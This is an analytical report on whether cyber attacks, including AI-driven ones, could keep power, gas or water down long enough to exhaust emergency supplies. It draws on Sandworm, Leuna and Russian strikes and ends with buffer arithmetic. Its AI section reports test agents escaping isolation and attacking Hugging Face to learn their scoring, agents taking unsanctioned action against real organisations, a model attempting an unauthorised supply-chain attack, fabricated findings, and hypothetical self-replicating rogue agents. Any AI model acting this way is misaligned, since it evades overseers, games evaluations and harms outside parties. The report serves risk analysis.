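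The outages Sandworm caused in Ukraine were 12 months and then almost six years apart. Engineers restored power within hours after the first two, so the attacks never came nearly as fast as engineers could repair the damage.

### Why hackers have struggled to keep the power off

Maschmeyer explains these results with a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from starting an operation to producing an effect. Intensity is how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches. Control is how well the attacker can direct the system and the effects of tampering with it. He argues that improving one of these usually worsens the other two.

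The argument starts from the fact that hackers work in secret and through somebody else's equipment. A bomber crew brings its own explosives, but hackers have to find a flaw in a system other people designed, get in unnoticed and learn how the equipment works before they can make it do anything useful to them. This takes time, and hurrying makes mistakes and discovery more likely. Reaching more systems adds to the risk, because any victim might notice. Attackers can lower the risk by preparing longer or attacking fewer places, but then they lose speed or intensity.

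Discovery is worse for a hacker than for an army. A city may be unable to stop a bomber it knows about. But a victim that finds a hacker can cancel the stolen logins, repair the flaw and remove the malware, Maschmeyer writes in a summary for Lawfare.

He tested the idea on five operations against Ukraine, four of them by Sandworm.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
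| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power | Staff restored power by hand within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power | Staff restored power by hand within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine alone | Spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
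| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 victims | Mostly brief, reversible disruption |

In 2015, Sandworm spent about three months preparing for each hour that the power was out. Nobody could sustain a long campaign at that rate. Maschmeyer gives 31 months of preparation for the second grid attack, but counts them from the same starting point in 2014 as the first. The second attack took only 12 months of extra work, so it was quicker than starting from nothing. It was also less effective than the first, partly because the defenders had practised.

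NotPetya fits less easily into Maschmeyer's theory. Sandworm took six months to build this malware, which spread by itself and permanently destroyed data. Maschmeyer estimates that it reduced Ukraine's economic output in 2017 by about 0.5 per cent. He reconciles it with his theory by pointing out that the hackers lost control of it. It damaged companies around the world, including Russia's state oil firm, and led to sanctions and criminal charges. Those consequences give a government reason to hold back, but they would matter much less to an attacker who didn't care where the damage landed.

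His measure of control is also partly circular. One of its four indicators is how long victims need to undo the effect, so an outage that engineers fix in 75 minutes counts as evidence of weak control. He then uses weak control to help explain why the outage was short. The preparation times are better evidence because he measures them separately, but there are only five cases, all from one conflict.

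One of his observations is also out of date. He wrote in 2021 that Sandworm had not reused its 2016 tools and had gone back to spying, but in 2022 it attacked the grid twice, once with a tool derived from them. Hackers may lose their access to a system when they attack it, but they keep what they have learned.

Other scholars agree that cyber operations have been slow but dispute the reason. Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's verdict of "limited utility" left out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that operations that depend on secrecy become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, takes weeks or months over operations that could take hours because it inherited the patient organisational habits of an intelligence agency. Bahrami and colleagues also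 attribute the limits to people, particularly to how many targets a team can study and how many operations it can run at once, and argue that AI could remove these limits. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security products.

Much of this dispute is about whether cyber attacks help a state get what it wants, not whether they can empty a town's emergency stores. NotPetya, for example, did lasting damage without changing Ukraine's foreign policy. Maschmeyer and the critics agree that human hackers have rarely kept a vital service down for long. If the need for secrecy explains this, the limit should hold for almost any attacker who has to break in unnoticed, but if the cause is a shortage of skilled people, the limit may not last.

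### Leuna, 1944: bombed as often as it was repaired

The best-documented case of an attacker who returned before engineers could finish repairs is from the Second World War. Germany made much of its fuel from coal, and its largest synthetic fuel works was at Leuna, near Leipzig. American and British aircraft attacked the plant 22 times between May 1944 and the end of the war. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a team the American government sent to study the results of the bombing, used the plant's records to describe what happened there in its 1945 summary report.

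| Raids | Production restarts | Output afterwards, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | About 10 days later | Partial |
| 28 May | 3 June | 75% in early July |
| 7 July | 9 July | 53% on 19 July |
| 20 July | About 3 days later | 35% on 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July, then five more up to 7 October | 14 October | 28% on 20 November |
| Six heavy raids in November and December | Partial production by January | 15% in January |

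Repair crews twice had the plant running again within about three days. But each recovery peaked lower than the one before, because the bombers returned before the crews had finished and because damage was accumulating. In May the crews had needed ten days to restart the plant, but after the raids at the end of July it was still closed after almost four weeks without another attack. From the first raid to the end of the war, Leuna produced on average 9 per cent of its capacity.

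The Allies photographed the fuel plants from the air to see which were working again, and according to the survey, they attacked the plants again as soon as production resumed. The timing of the raids matched the repairs only loosely, because bombers also had to wait for the weather and had other targets. Leuna had almost six weeks to recover after the 28 May raid but only eight days after the 20 July raid.

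Germany's oil reserves delayed a shortage, but the bombing outlasted them. The survey found that the country used more oil than it produced from May 1944 onwards, and that its reserves were practically gone six months later. The government put as many as 350,000 people to work repairing the fuel plants, dispersing them and building new ones underground, but the war ended before they had finished the underground sites.

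American bombers hit the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt hard in August and October 1943 and then stayed away for about four months. German industry drew on its stocks of bearings, redesigned machines to need fewer of them and moved production elsewhere. The survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably reduced essential war production. The pause may not fully explain the difference from Leuna, because bearings were easier than fuel to stockpile and to make in small workshops. But the four months clearly helped, and Leuna never had a gap that long while it was a target.

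The attacker also needed 6,552 bomber flights and more than 18,000 tons of bombs to shut down Leuna, a single plant.

### Russian strikes on Ukrainian power and gas

Russia's missile and drone campaign against Ukraine's energy supply has lasted far longer than any of the cyber attacks. It began in earnest on 10 October 2022, as the weather turned cold, and large waves of strikes followed every week or two until the end of the year. In mid-November Ukraine's prime minister said that almost half of the energy system was out of action. After the strike of 23 November, most Ukrainian consumers temporarily lost power. The strikes eased in March 2023, and by April Ukraine had repaired enough to export electricity again.

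The dates fit a plan to make people freeze, but Russia may have had other reasons for the timing. President Vladimir Putin presented the first wave as revenge for an explosion two days earlier on the bridge to Crimea, and Russia was losing ground at the front that autumn.

The next major wave started in March 2024, at the end of winter. This time Russia concentrated on power stations, and by June Ukraine had lost about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky. That was about half of its peak demand the winter before. A wrecked power station can take more than a year to rebuild, so a strike in April can still cause a shortage the following January.

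The attacks on Ukraine's gas supply are better evidence that attackers choose their timing. Ukraine fills its underground stores between spring and autumn and draws them down in winter. Strikes in February and March 2025 cut gas production when the stores were already very low. On 3 October 2025, shortly before the heating season, Russia carried out what the state gas company called the war's biggest attack on its production sites. Bloomberg reported that it had knocked out about 60 per cent of the country's gas production. Ukraine then had to buy more gas abroad when it would normally have been finishing its own stockpile. No known Russian document gives this as the reason for the date, but an attacker who wanted to leave a country short of stored gas would choose about the same weeks.

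In January 2026 the strikes also undid recent repairs. An attack on 9 January left about 6,000 apartment blocks in Kyiv without heating, roughly half of the city's total, and the mayor, Vitali Klitschko, advised residents to leave temporarily if they could. Crews reconnected most of the blocks, but on 20 January another attack cut off heating to more than 5,600, most of which, Klitschko said, had only just got it back. The attacks came eleven days apart, close to the interval at Leuna. This pattern doesn't prove that Russia was watching the repairs, because a handful of large plants heat most of Kyiv, and any second strike on them would affect many of the same homes.

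Russia paused its strikes on the power system at the end of the month. US President Donald Trump said he had asked Putin for the pause because of the extreme cold. Russia attacked the energy system again in the first days of February, with temperatures near minus 20, and Zelensky accused it of having used the pause to save up missiles. A pause lets both sides restock, so the defenders gain from it only if they repair faster than the attacker rearms.

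Ukraine has kept a reduced electricity supply going in several ways. Grid operators cut off districts in turn, on a published timetable, so that most people get some hours of power a day. Even a few hours let people charge batteries, cook and fill water containers, which counts as resupply in the endurance formula. Repair crews draw on stocks of spare transformers, many of them donated, and engineers have built concrete shelters around the most important ones. Hospitals and water companies have installed small generators, which are harder to knock out than one big power station. Heated public tents provide electricity and internet access to people who have neither at home.

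Much of the rest comes from abroad. Ukraine joined its grid to the European one in March 2022, three weeks after the invasion, and has imported power, gas and equipment from countries that Russia was not bombing. It resembles the stricken region with untouched neighbours. Without those neighbours, the same strikes would probably have brought Ukraine below minimum service much sooner.

### Where the comparison with bombing breaks down

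Evidence from bombing overstates how long a typical cyber attack would keep a service down. A bombed boiler house has to be rebuilt, but most cyber attacks leave the machinery intact, so engineers can restore service by switching to manual control or reloading the software, as Ukraine's did in 2015 and 2016. Some cyber attacks do destroy equipment, which software fixes can't repair. USIP cites an estimate that the Stuxnet virus, discovered in 2010, destroyed at least 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant.

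Returning is also harder for a hacker than for a bomber crew. The crews who attacked Leuna in May could fly much the same route in July, but a hacker who causes an outage shows the victim that there is a way in, and may lose it within days. That depends on the victim acting. The Ukrainian power companies had noticed the intruders months before the 2015 blackout and took no action. Even a clean-up can fail, as it did in the US state governments.

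An attacker who plans to return also has to know when. Allied commanders could judge the repairs at Leuna by photographing its chimneys. A hacker still inside a network may see much more, even the fuel level in a tank, but isolating the network would normally end that access. The hacker would then have to judge the repairs from news reports and social media.

The steady decline at Leuna, from 75 per cent of capacity to 15, is also a poor guide to a cyber campaign, because it came largely from physical damage that accumulated faster than crews could repair it. A water works that rebuilds its control computers from clean copies can return to full output after the fifth attack as well as after the first. Its weak points would be the people doing the rebuilding, the spare parts they use up, and the copies, if the attacker reached them before anyone noticed.

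## Could AI systems keep a campaign going?

If human hackers' disruptions have been short because skilled people are scarce, AI might make longer ones possible. By December 2026, the best AI models could take over a well-protected test network in a day or two without help. Nobody has shown that they can keep real services down for months. The longest known operation in which AI did much of the hackers' work lasted nine months, but people ran it, and they were after information.

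To outlast buffers of several weeks or months, a campaign would need:

- fresh ways into networks, because victims close the old ones
- coordination across many targets, so that neighbouring regions can't help each other
- knowledge of the physical equipment at each site
- computing power and money
- a way to carry on after defenders shut down some of its machines or accounts.

AI wouldn't have to supply all of this. A hostile state already has money and engineers who understand power stations, so it might want AI only to break into computer systems. An AI system that nobody controls would have to meet every need itself. Ee, Rosen and colleagues note in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* that a system under human direction can rely on its operators to rebuild its infrastructure after a shutdown, although their involvement makes the attack easier to trace.

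### Fresh ways in

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and measures how far AI models get in attacking them on their own. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack to take it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

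AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished the range in six of ten attempts in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it three times, up from the two initially reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But the range had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

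AISI then made its ranges harder. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers the hardest so far. Zero Energy has much stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in for the models to find.

| Range | Model | Attempts completed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
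| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

The counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one run that an unrelated fault cut short. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be the time of its fastest run. The range took five months to build.

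The result has large caveats. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. A setup error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security staff were watching the network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because more computing power or a human guide could improve them.

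Zero Energy shows that a model can pursue one goal for almost two days without losing track of it. But the 23 successes were all separate first attacks. After a break-in, a water company would remove the intruder, fix the vulnerability and wait for a second attempt. Nobody did this after the test attacks. A lasting campaign depends on that second attempt and later ones, which AISI's ranges haven't tested.

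There is some indirect evidence that an attacker would keep finding ways in. Bahrami and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software, including software that automated tools had already searched for years. If ordinary software still contains that many flaws, fixing one after each attack wouldn't stop a capable attacker for long. Fixing them would help more at a plant that runs a few old programs and has few connections to other systems.

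### Longer tasks and longer campaigns

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks a model can complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that the task length at which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

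AISI has the same problem with its separate set of short cyber tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Both measures stop at one or two working days, so they can't show whether a model could keep a campaign going for a month.

AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of task AI models can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Three months of full-time work is roughly 500 hours, or five doublings from 16 hours. At that rate, models would reach that length in about 21 months, around the end of 2027. Ee and colleagues used older and slower doubling times of seven and eight months, and guessed that AI systems able to run whole campaigns alone might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They call this a naive extrapolation, and the estimate based on the faster doubling time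 is one too.

But a three-month campaign could be split into several hundred one-day tasks, with a fresh agent reading the last one's notes. Retries also help. A model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, as the newer Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 94 per cent of the time. This figure holds only if a failed attempt alerts nobody. On a live network, a failure might well lead staff to close the way in, which would lower the next attempt's chance of success.

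The length of task an AI agent can complete is therefore a poor measure of how long a campaign could last. Agents that can only complete short tasks could keep a campaign going if somebody organised them well, and even more capable agents might fail if the defenders learned faster than they did.

### Many targets at once

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included government agencies, banks, technology firms and chemical manufacturers (Kozlowskyj, *Anthropic AI cyberattacks*, 2025). Anthropic disclosed the case in November and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said Claude had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work (Axios, *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*, 2025). People still chose the targets and approved the main steps.

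Thirty targets are a lot for a small team to handle at once, but the operation seems to have broken into only a few of them. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated or made up its findings. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* notes that the campaign's impact is unknown. The campaign ended quickly once Anthropic noticed it. The company investigated for about ten days and banned the accounts as it found them.

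Bahrami and colleagues describe a longer but less famous case, in which another Chinese group used Claude over nine months against telecoms companies, government databases and agricultural systems in Vietnam. The AI gave advice, wrote code and planned next steps, so it was closer to a very capable assistant than to an independent attacker. Nine months is longer than nearly any emergency buffer. But the hackers seem to have been collecting information, which works best when nothing breaks. The case shows that people can use AI continuously for that long, but not whether they could have caused outages for any part of that time.

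The best evidence about large groups of agents comes from an accident. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test was supposed to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the outside world. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated the incident. They reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim appears to have been to find out how the test was scored.

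Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. That was nine days after the start of the attack, which had lasted three days. Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* calls the agents rogue. The case falls short of loss of control in the strict sense because the agents were running on computers that OpenAI could switch off, so regaining control wasn't extremely difficult.

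Seven hundred agents working together is much more coordination than any known hacking team has managed. But they targeted only one company, and three days is no longer than the EU's recommended emergency kit is meant to last. Just Security describes such incidents as warning shots, limited enough to learn from without much harm, which seems fair for this one. How long the agents would have continued is unknown.

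AISI also had its own incident in 2026, when agents in a routine cyber test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they get from someone else. These cases make it more plausible that a campaign could begin without anyone ordering it. They are weaker evidence that such a campaign could continue without human help, because the agents were inside test facilities whose operators could intervene.

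### Knowing how the equipment works

A model that has taken over an office network still has to affect the physical plant. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates industrial controls. Mythos Preview failed on it in April because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI drew no conclusion about the industrial part. A month later, the newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts. Zero Energy is also difficult, but it simulates a research company and contains no pumps or breakers.

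Three successes on one small simulated plant are weak evidence of how AI systems would perform against a hundred real ones. A water works may have 30-year-old controllers whose settings are recorded only in a binder. Sandworm took months or years to prepare attacks on a few substations in one country, and still made a basic error in 2016. AI could shorten this preparation by reading stolen manuals and drawings, which large utilities have plenty of, but it would help less where nobody wrote the information down.

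Mistakes matter less to an attacker who only wants the water off than to one who wants a precise effect on a chosen date, which requires understanding the equipment. To shut off the water, an attacker can wipe the computers and hope that staff can't run the plant by hand for long. That takes much less knowledge, but it leaves the pumps intact and the plant easier to restart.

Information about people would help an attacker choose when to strike. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, imagine an agent that disrupts an election. It learns from stolen documents when officials will print the voter rolls, and strikes just before. An agent could also read internal mail to find out when a fuel depot expects its next delivery. Human attackers could already do this, but there is little sign in the recorded cases that they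 have. An agent would need little effort to do it because it can read every mailbox it steals.

### Computing power and money

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. If an attacker had to break into each of 100 utilities from scratch every day for 90 days, at that price per break-in, the 9,000 runs would cost about $1.5 million. With the older GPT-6 Astra, at $429 a run, they would cost $3.9 million. A government or a large ransomware gang could pay either sum.

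The actual cost would be higher, because defenders would be fighting back and the attacker would have to do more than break in. Even ten times the cost would be unlikely to stop a state. Access to the models is a bigger obstacle, because the companies that make the strongest ones monitor their customers and can close an account, as Anthropic did.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, weaken this obstacle. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A full run on the cyber range The Last Ones cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, though neither model finished the range.

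Once a developer has released such a model, nobody can withdraw it. If the gap held, an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, would appear between about January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps, so that date could easily be wrong by a year. For a long campaign, the date matters less than the trend towards more capable open models, because an attacker who starts on a company's model risks losing it in the first week, while one with a private copy can keep it for as long as they have the hardware.

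### Surviving a takedown

Dubber and Lazar make the strongest claim about duration. They argue that a rogue robot or drone soon runs out of fuel, ammunition and spare parts, but that a software agent needs none of these and can copy itself. Once copies are running on many networks, cutting one link or seizing one machine wouldn't stop it. The agent could also split itself across several computers and store each part more than once, so that the remaining parts could replace whatever defenders removed. Defenders couldn't be sure they had finished until they had found every fragment. Dubber and Lazar think that eliminating such a system might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

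They describe this as a near-future danger and say there is no public evidence that anyone has deployed such an agent. They concede that a model spread over distant computers would run slowly, because its parts would have to exchange a lot of data over unreliable connections. They think a well-funded state could solve these engineering problems within a few years.

The comparison with drones understates how much AI software depends on supply lines. A capable model needs expensive chips, steady electricity and usually a data centre whose owner pays the bills. Cloud companies can cut off customers, and a firm whose AI chips were busy around the clock for no known reason would probably notice eventually. A campaign against the power grid might also cut power to its own computers, which would then depend on the data centre's diesel. The attacker could avoid this by running everything abroad,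 but would then rely on network links that the victim might cut.

Dubber and Lazar already answer part of this objection. They list thefts in which hackers moved hundreds of gigabytes without timely detection, so moving a large model might also go unnoticed. The agent could place full copies only on idle chips and leave small programs elsewhere to reinstall them. They also point to the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any intelligence. However, those worms were only a few hundred kilobytes and could run on any office computer, unlike the model Dubber and Lazar have in mind.

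Surviving is also much easier than keeping up an attack. An agent hidden on a dozen machines might be impossible to eradicate, yet have far too little computing power to keep a hundred utilities offline. Dubber and Lazar expect a rogue agent to be active only now and then, to avoid detection, so households could restock in between. Defenders still couldn't safely ignore a hidden remnant, because it would become more dangerous if it later got more computing power.

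AISI's 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, tests some of the skills an AI system would need to keep a campaign going. It divides self-replication into getting resources, stealing a copy of the model, installing it on other computers and keeping it running there. With ten tries at each task, the strongest of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine at the hardest level. The models could rent cloud computers and copy themselves when security was weak. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The second weakness bears most directly on how long a campaign could last. AISI concluded that the models posed no credible threat of replicating by themselves.

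AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives a success rate of 60 per cent on its self-replication tests, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The tasks were simplified, and the models tested are now several generations old. Hacking scores have risen since then, so AISI's reassuring conclusion of 2025 is probably out of date. However, no published result shows a newer model keeping copies of itself alive for weeks against people trying to remove them. Ee and colleagues also think loss of control is unlikely with the earliest autonomous attack systems, because the system would have to support itself and stick to its own aims while many parties tried to shut it down.

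### A hundred million people for a week

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, estimates that an attack on the American grid would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage. GovAI describes this as four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyber attack on record. A comparison with the 2015 attack in Ukraine gives a similar ratio. That attack left 230,000 people without power for up to six hours, or at most 57,500 person-days. Cutting power to 100 million people for a week would amount to 700 million person-days, about 12,000 times as much.

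GovAI examines two ways an attacker could cause such an outage. One is to physically damage equipment that is hard to replace. The other is to set off a cascading blackout, in which each failure overloads the next part of the grid, and then keep the power off. GovAI finds no single narrow technical bottleneck for either. The limiting factor appears to be the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

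An attacker who wrecks transformers needs great capacity for only a day, because the power stays off without further work. If the equipment is intact, engineers will restart the grid piece by piece, and the attacker has to disable those pieces again. By then every utility in the country is on guard, and many have cut their outside connections. Keeping the power off for a week this way would take repeated break-ins, which no AI test has yet measured.

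GovAI sets its threshold in dollars, which are a poor guide to whether buffers run out. It regards $10 billion attacks as qualitatively easier. If damage rises in proportion to person-days, $10 billion could mean ten million people without power for a week or 100 million for about 17 hours. Almost everyone has enough food at home for 17 hours, but a week would exhaust a 72-hour kit and use up all of the week's supplies that Sweden asks for. An attack that GovAI regards as easier could therefore be more dangerous for the people it hits if it affects fewer of them for longer, although the other 300 million Americans could send help.

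The centre doubts that this scenario should trigger costly restrictions on AI. A system that let low-skilled attackers do $100 billion of damage to the grid would probably pose worse risks elsewhere. The most capable states may already be able to do that much damage, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside a war. That reasoning is less reassuring about wartime attacks or agents that act without orders.

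Bahrami and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that AI could remove the human limits on cyber attacks by working on every target continuously and quickly replacing tools it has used. Because a routine software update can cut off a hacker's access, they imagine a system that constantly checks its footholds and adapts when something changes. It would also keep several ways into each target, so losing one after an attack would hardly matter. They think such a system could hold a power grid offline for weeks, with costs comparable to those of physical destruction.

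This would also loosen Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control, though they leave open whether AI breaks it or only shifts it. They acknowledge that public sources contain no complete example of such a campaign. The nearest case they cite is Israel's long-held access to Iranian fuel, steel and banking networks, which they believe is too much for people to monitor unaided. This is an inference, and the record doesn't support it well. The first attack on Iran's petrol stations came in 2021, before today's AI agents existed, and Volt Typhoon kept its access to American networks for years without any known help from AI.

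GovAI says that operational capacity is the limit, and Bahrami and colleagues say that AI will supply it, so the two works disagree less than it seems. The incidents so far partly support both. The hackers Anthropic reported worked on about 30 targets with a small team, which is within GovAI's "dozens", but they were spying and didn't have to act against every target at once. The 700 agents at Hugging Face coordinated closely against a single target. Nobody has yet used many coordinated agents to disrupt many different utilities at once. Still, capacity looks like less of an obstacle than it was in 2024, and it would be unwise to size buffers on the assumption that it will remain one.

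A test with people defending the network would settle more of the argument. If human hackers were held back mainly by the need to stay hidden, a defence team should slow the AI models down a great deal, because the models have so far succeeded where alarms had no consequences. If the main constraint was a shortage of skilled labour, defenders might slow the models only a little. AISI has said it plans to add active defences to its ranges.

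### When the defenders use AI too

The ability to find flaws also helps people fix them. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2025, AI systems found 86 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 68 per cent. A year earlier they had found 37 per cent. Google's Big Sleep agent discovered a flaw that attackers were about to use, and the process from detection to repair took 48 hours. Bahrami and colleagues cite both cases as the main argument against their own view.

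AISI staff tried this over two weeks by having several models search a test copy of their research platform for configuration mistakes, and they found and fixed several real ones. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a central channel through which operators of critical infrastructure can work with the government and AI companies to repair flaws before anyone exploits them. S&P Global reports that the order also directs federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, and that the association of public power utilities has started its own programme.

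Bahrami and colleagues still expect attackers to have the advantage for now, because an attacker needs only one way in and can run a model without restrictions, while a defender has to protect everything and go through procurement and compliance first. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, adds that the most powerful AI uses a lot of computing, so a defender may be unable to afford it for every system it owns, while an attacker can spend the same money on attacking a few of them.

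The attacker could lose part of this advantage over a long campaign. When a company fixes a flaw in widely used software, every customer who installs the update is protected from it, so an attacker who exploits the flaw at one utility may lose the use of it at hundreds of others. Defenders also learn more with each attack. Whether the advantage shrinks depends on how quickly AI finds new flaws and how quickly utilities install the updates.

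Installing updates is likely to be the slow part. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, which an office can do by restarting its computers overnight. A power station may have to wait for its next planned shutdown, and some of its equipment is so old that nobody makes updates for it any more. Haigh advises taking systems offline if staff can't scan, update or monitor them properly. The utility then has to run them by hand or do without them for as long as the campaign lasts.

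## How repeated and timed attacks run down a stock

A series of short outages can empty a store just as one long outage can, if each starts before people have restocked. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how quickly this would happen and whether a bigger store or faster restocking would do more to prevent it. The examples use invented numbers.

### Seven days of food against three-day outages

Suppose a buffer holds S days of supply. Each outage stops deliveries for L days and is followed by G normal days. On each normal day, deliveries cover that day's use and add q days' worth of supply to the store, where q is the restocking rate. Each outage therefore drains L days of supply, and the normal days after it restore qG days, or less if the store fills up first.

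The buffer lasts indefinitely if a full store covers one outage (S ≥ L) and each gap between outages is long enough to replace what the last one used (qG ≥ L). If only the second condition fails, the store has a net loss of L − qG in every cycle until it can no longer cover an outage.

Suppose a household has seven days of food stored and can add a tenth of a day's food each normal day. Outages last three days, with ten normal days between them.

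| Outage | Days | Food at the start | Food at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 3 | 7 days | 4 days |
| Second | 14 to 16 | 5 days | 2 days |
| Third | 27 to 29 | 3 days | None |
| Fourth | 40 to 42 | 1 day | Runs out on day 40 |

The family finishes its stored food at the end of the third outage, just as the shops reopen. Nobody has gone hungry, so the family might conclude that seven days of food was enough. It runs out of food on day 40, one day into the fourth outage, after a total of only ten days without supply.

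The household could have stored more food or restocked faster.

| Full store | Restocked per normal day | Food runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Nothing | Day 27 |
| 7 days | 0.1 days' worth | Day 40 |
| 14 days | 0.1 days' worth | Day 80 |
| 7 days | 0.2 days' worth | Day 67 |
| 7 days | 0.25 days' worth | Day 120 |
| 7 days | 0.3 days' worth | Never |

A second week of food delays the shortage from day 40 to day 80. Raising the restocking rate to 0.3 days of food per day prevents the shortage, because ten days at that rate replace exactly what a three-day outage uses. The household would need 29 days of food to get through six months of these outages at the slower rate, but only three at the faster one.

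When repeated attacks have no known end, the restocking rate matters more than the size of the store. But doubling the rate to 0.2 gets the household only to day 67, which is not as long as doubling the store would. If planners had good reason to think a campaign would be over in two months, buying the extra food would be the better choice.

The restocking rate, q, also determines how much disruption the attacker has to cause. The store shrinks over time if supply is off for more than q/(1 + q) of days. This threshold is one day in 11 at a rate of 0.1 and three days in 13 at a rate of 0.3. After a three-day outage, a household restocking at 0.1 needs 30 days without another outage to recover.

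A larger store still helps when attacks are irregular. Suppose the household restocks at 0.3 days of food per day and the gaps alternate between 5 and 15 days, still averaging ten. With a three-day store, it runs out during the second outage, because five days of restocking have put back only a day and a half of food, and the longer gap comes too late to help. A store of four and a half days would be enough.

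A household can easily buy 30 per cent more food than it eats, but a whole country can do so only if its farms, factories and lorries have that much spare capacity. In the example with a rate of 0.1, people could instead stop the stock from shrinking by eating about 16 per cent less throughout the campaign, including on normal days, when the shops are open and the danger may seem to have passed.

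### Batteries that never get time to charge

Ukraine's mobile phone companies have had this problem with the batteries at their masts. In mid-2024, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Telecom operators, Internet providers cannot always ensure network operation during power outages*, the largest company, Kyivstar, had batteries that could run a mast for up to four hours and took four to six hours to recharge. An hour of mains power therefore restored 40 minutes to an hour of running time. If the power had alternated between four hours off and four hours on, a mast with batteries that took six hours to recharge would have kept running through the first outage but failed two hours and 40 minutes into the second.

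Kyivstar said that outages were so unpredictable in number and length that its batteries didn't have enough time to recharge. It planned to buy more batteries and generators. For its home internet service, it was also testing faster-charging batteries, which raise q as well as S.

Bigger batteries can make recharging harder. Ukraine's network authority ordered operators to keep mobile and internet services running for ten hours without mains power. Kyivstar, Vodafone and lifecell replied in a joint statement, reported by Ukrainian News Agency, that they would need enough hours of electricity to charge the extra batteries. They said they would also need permission to draw more current, because the extra batteries would double the load on the power system.

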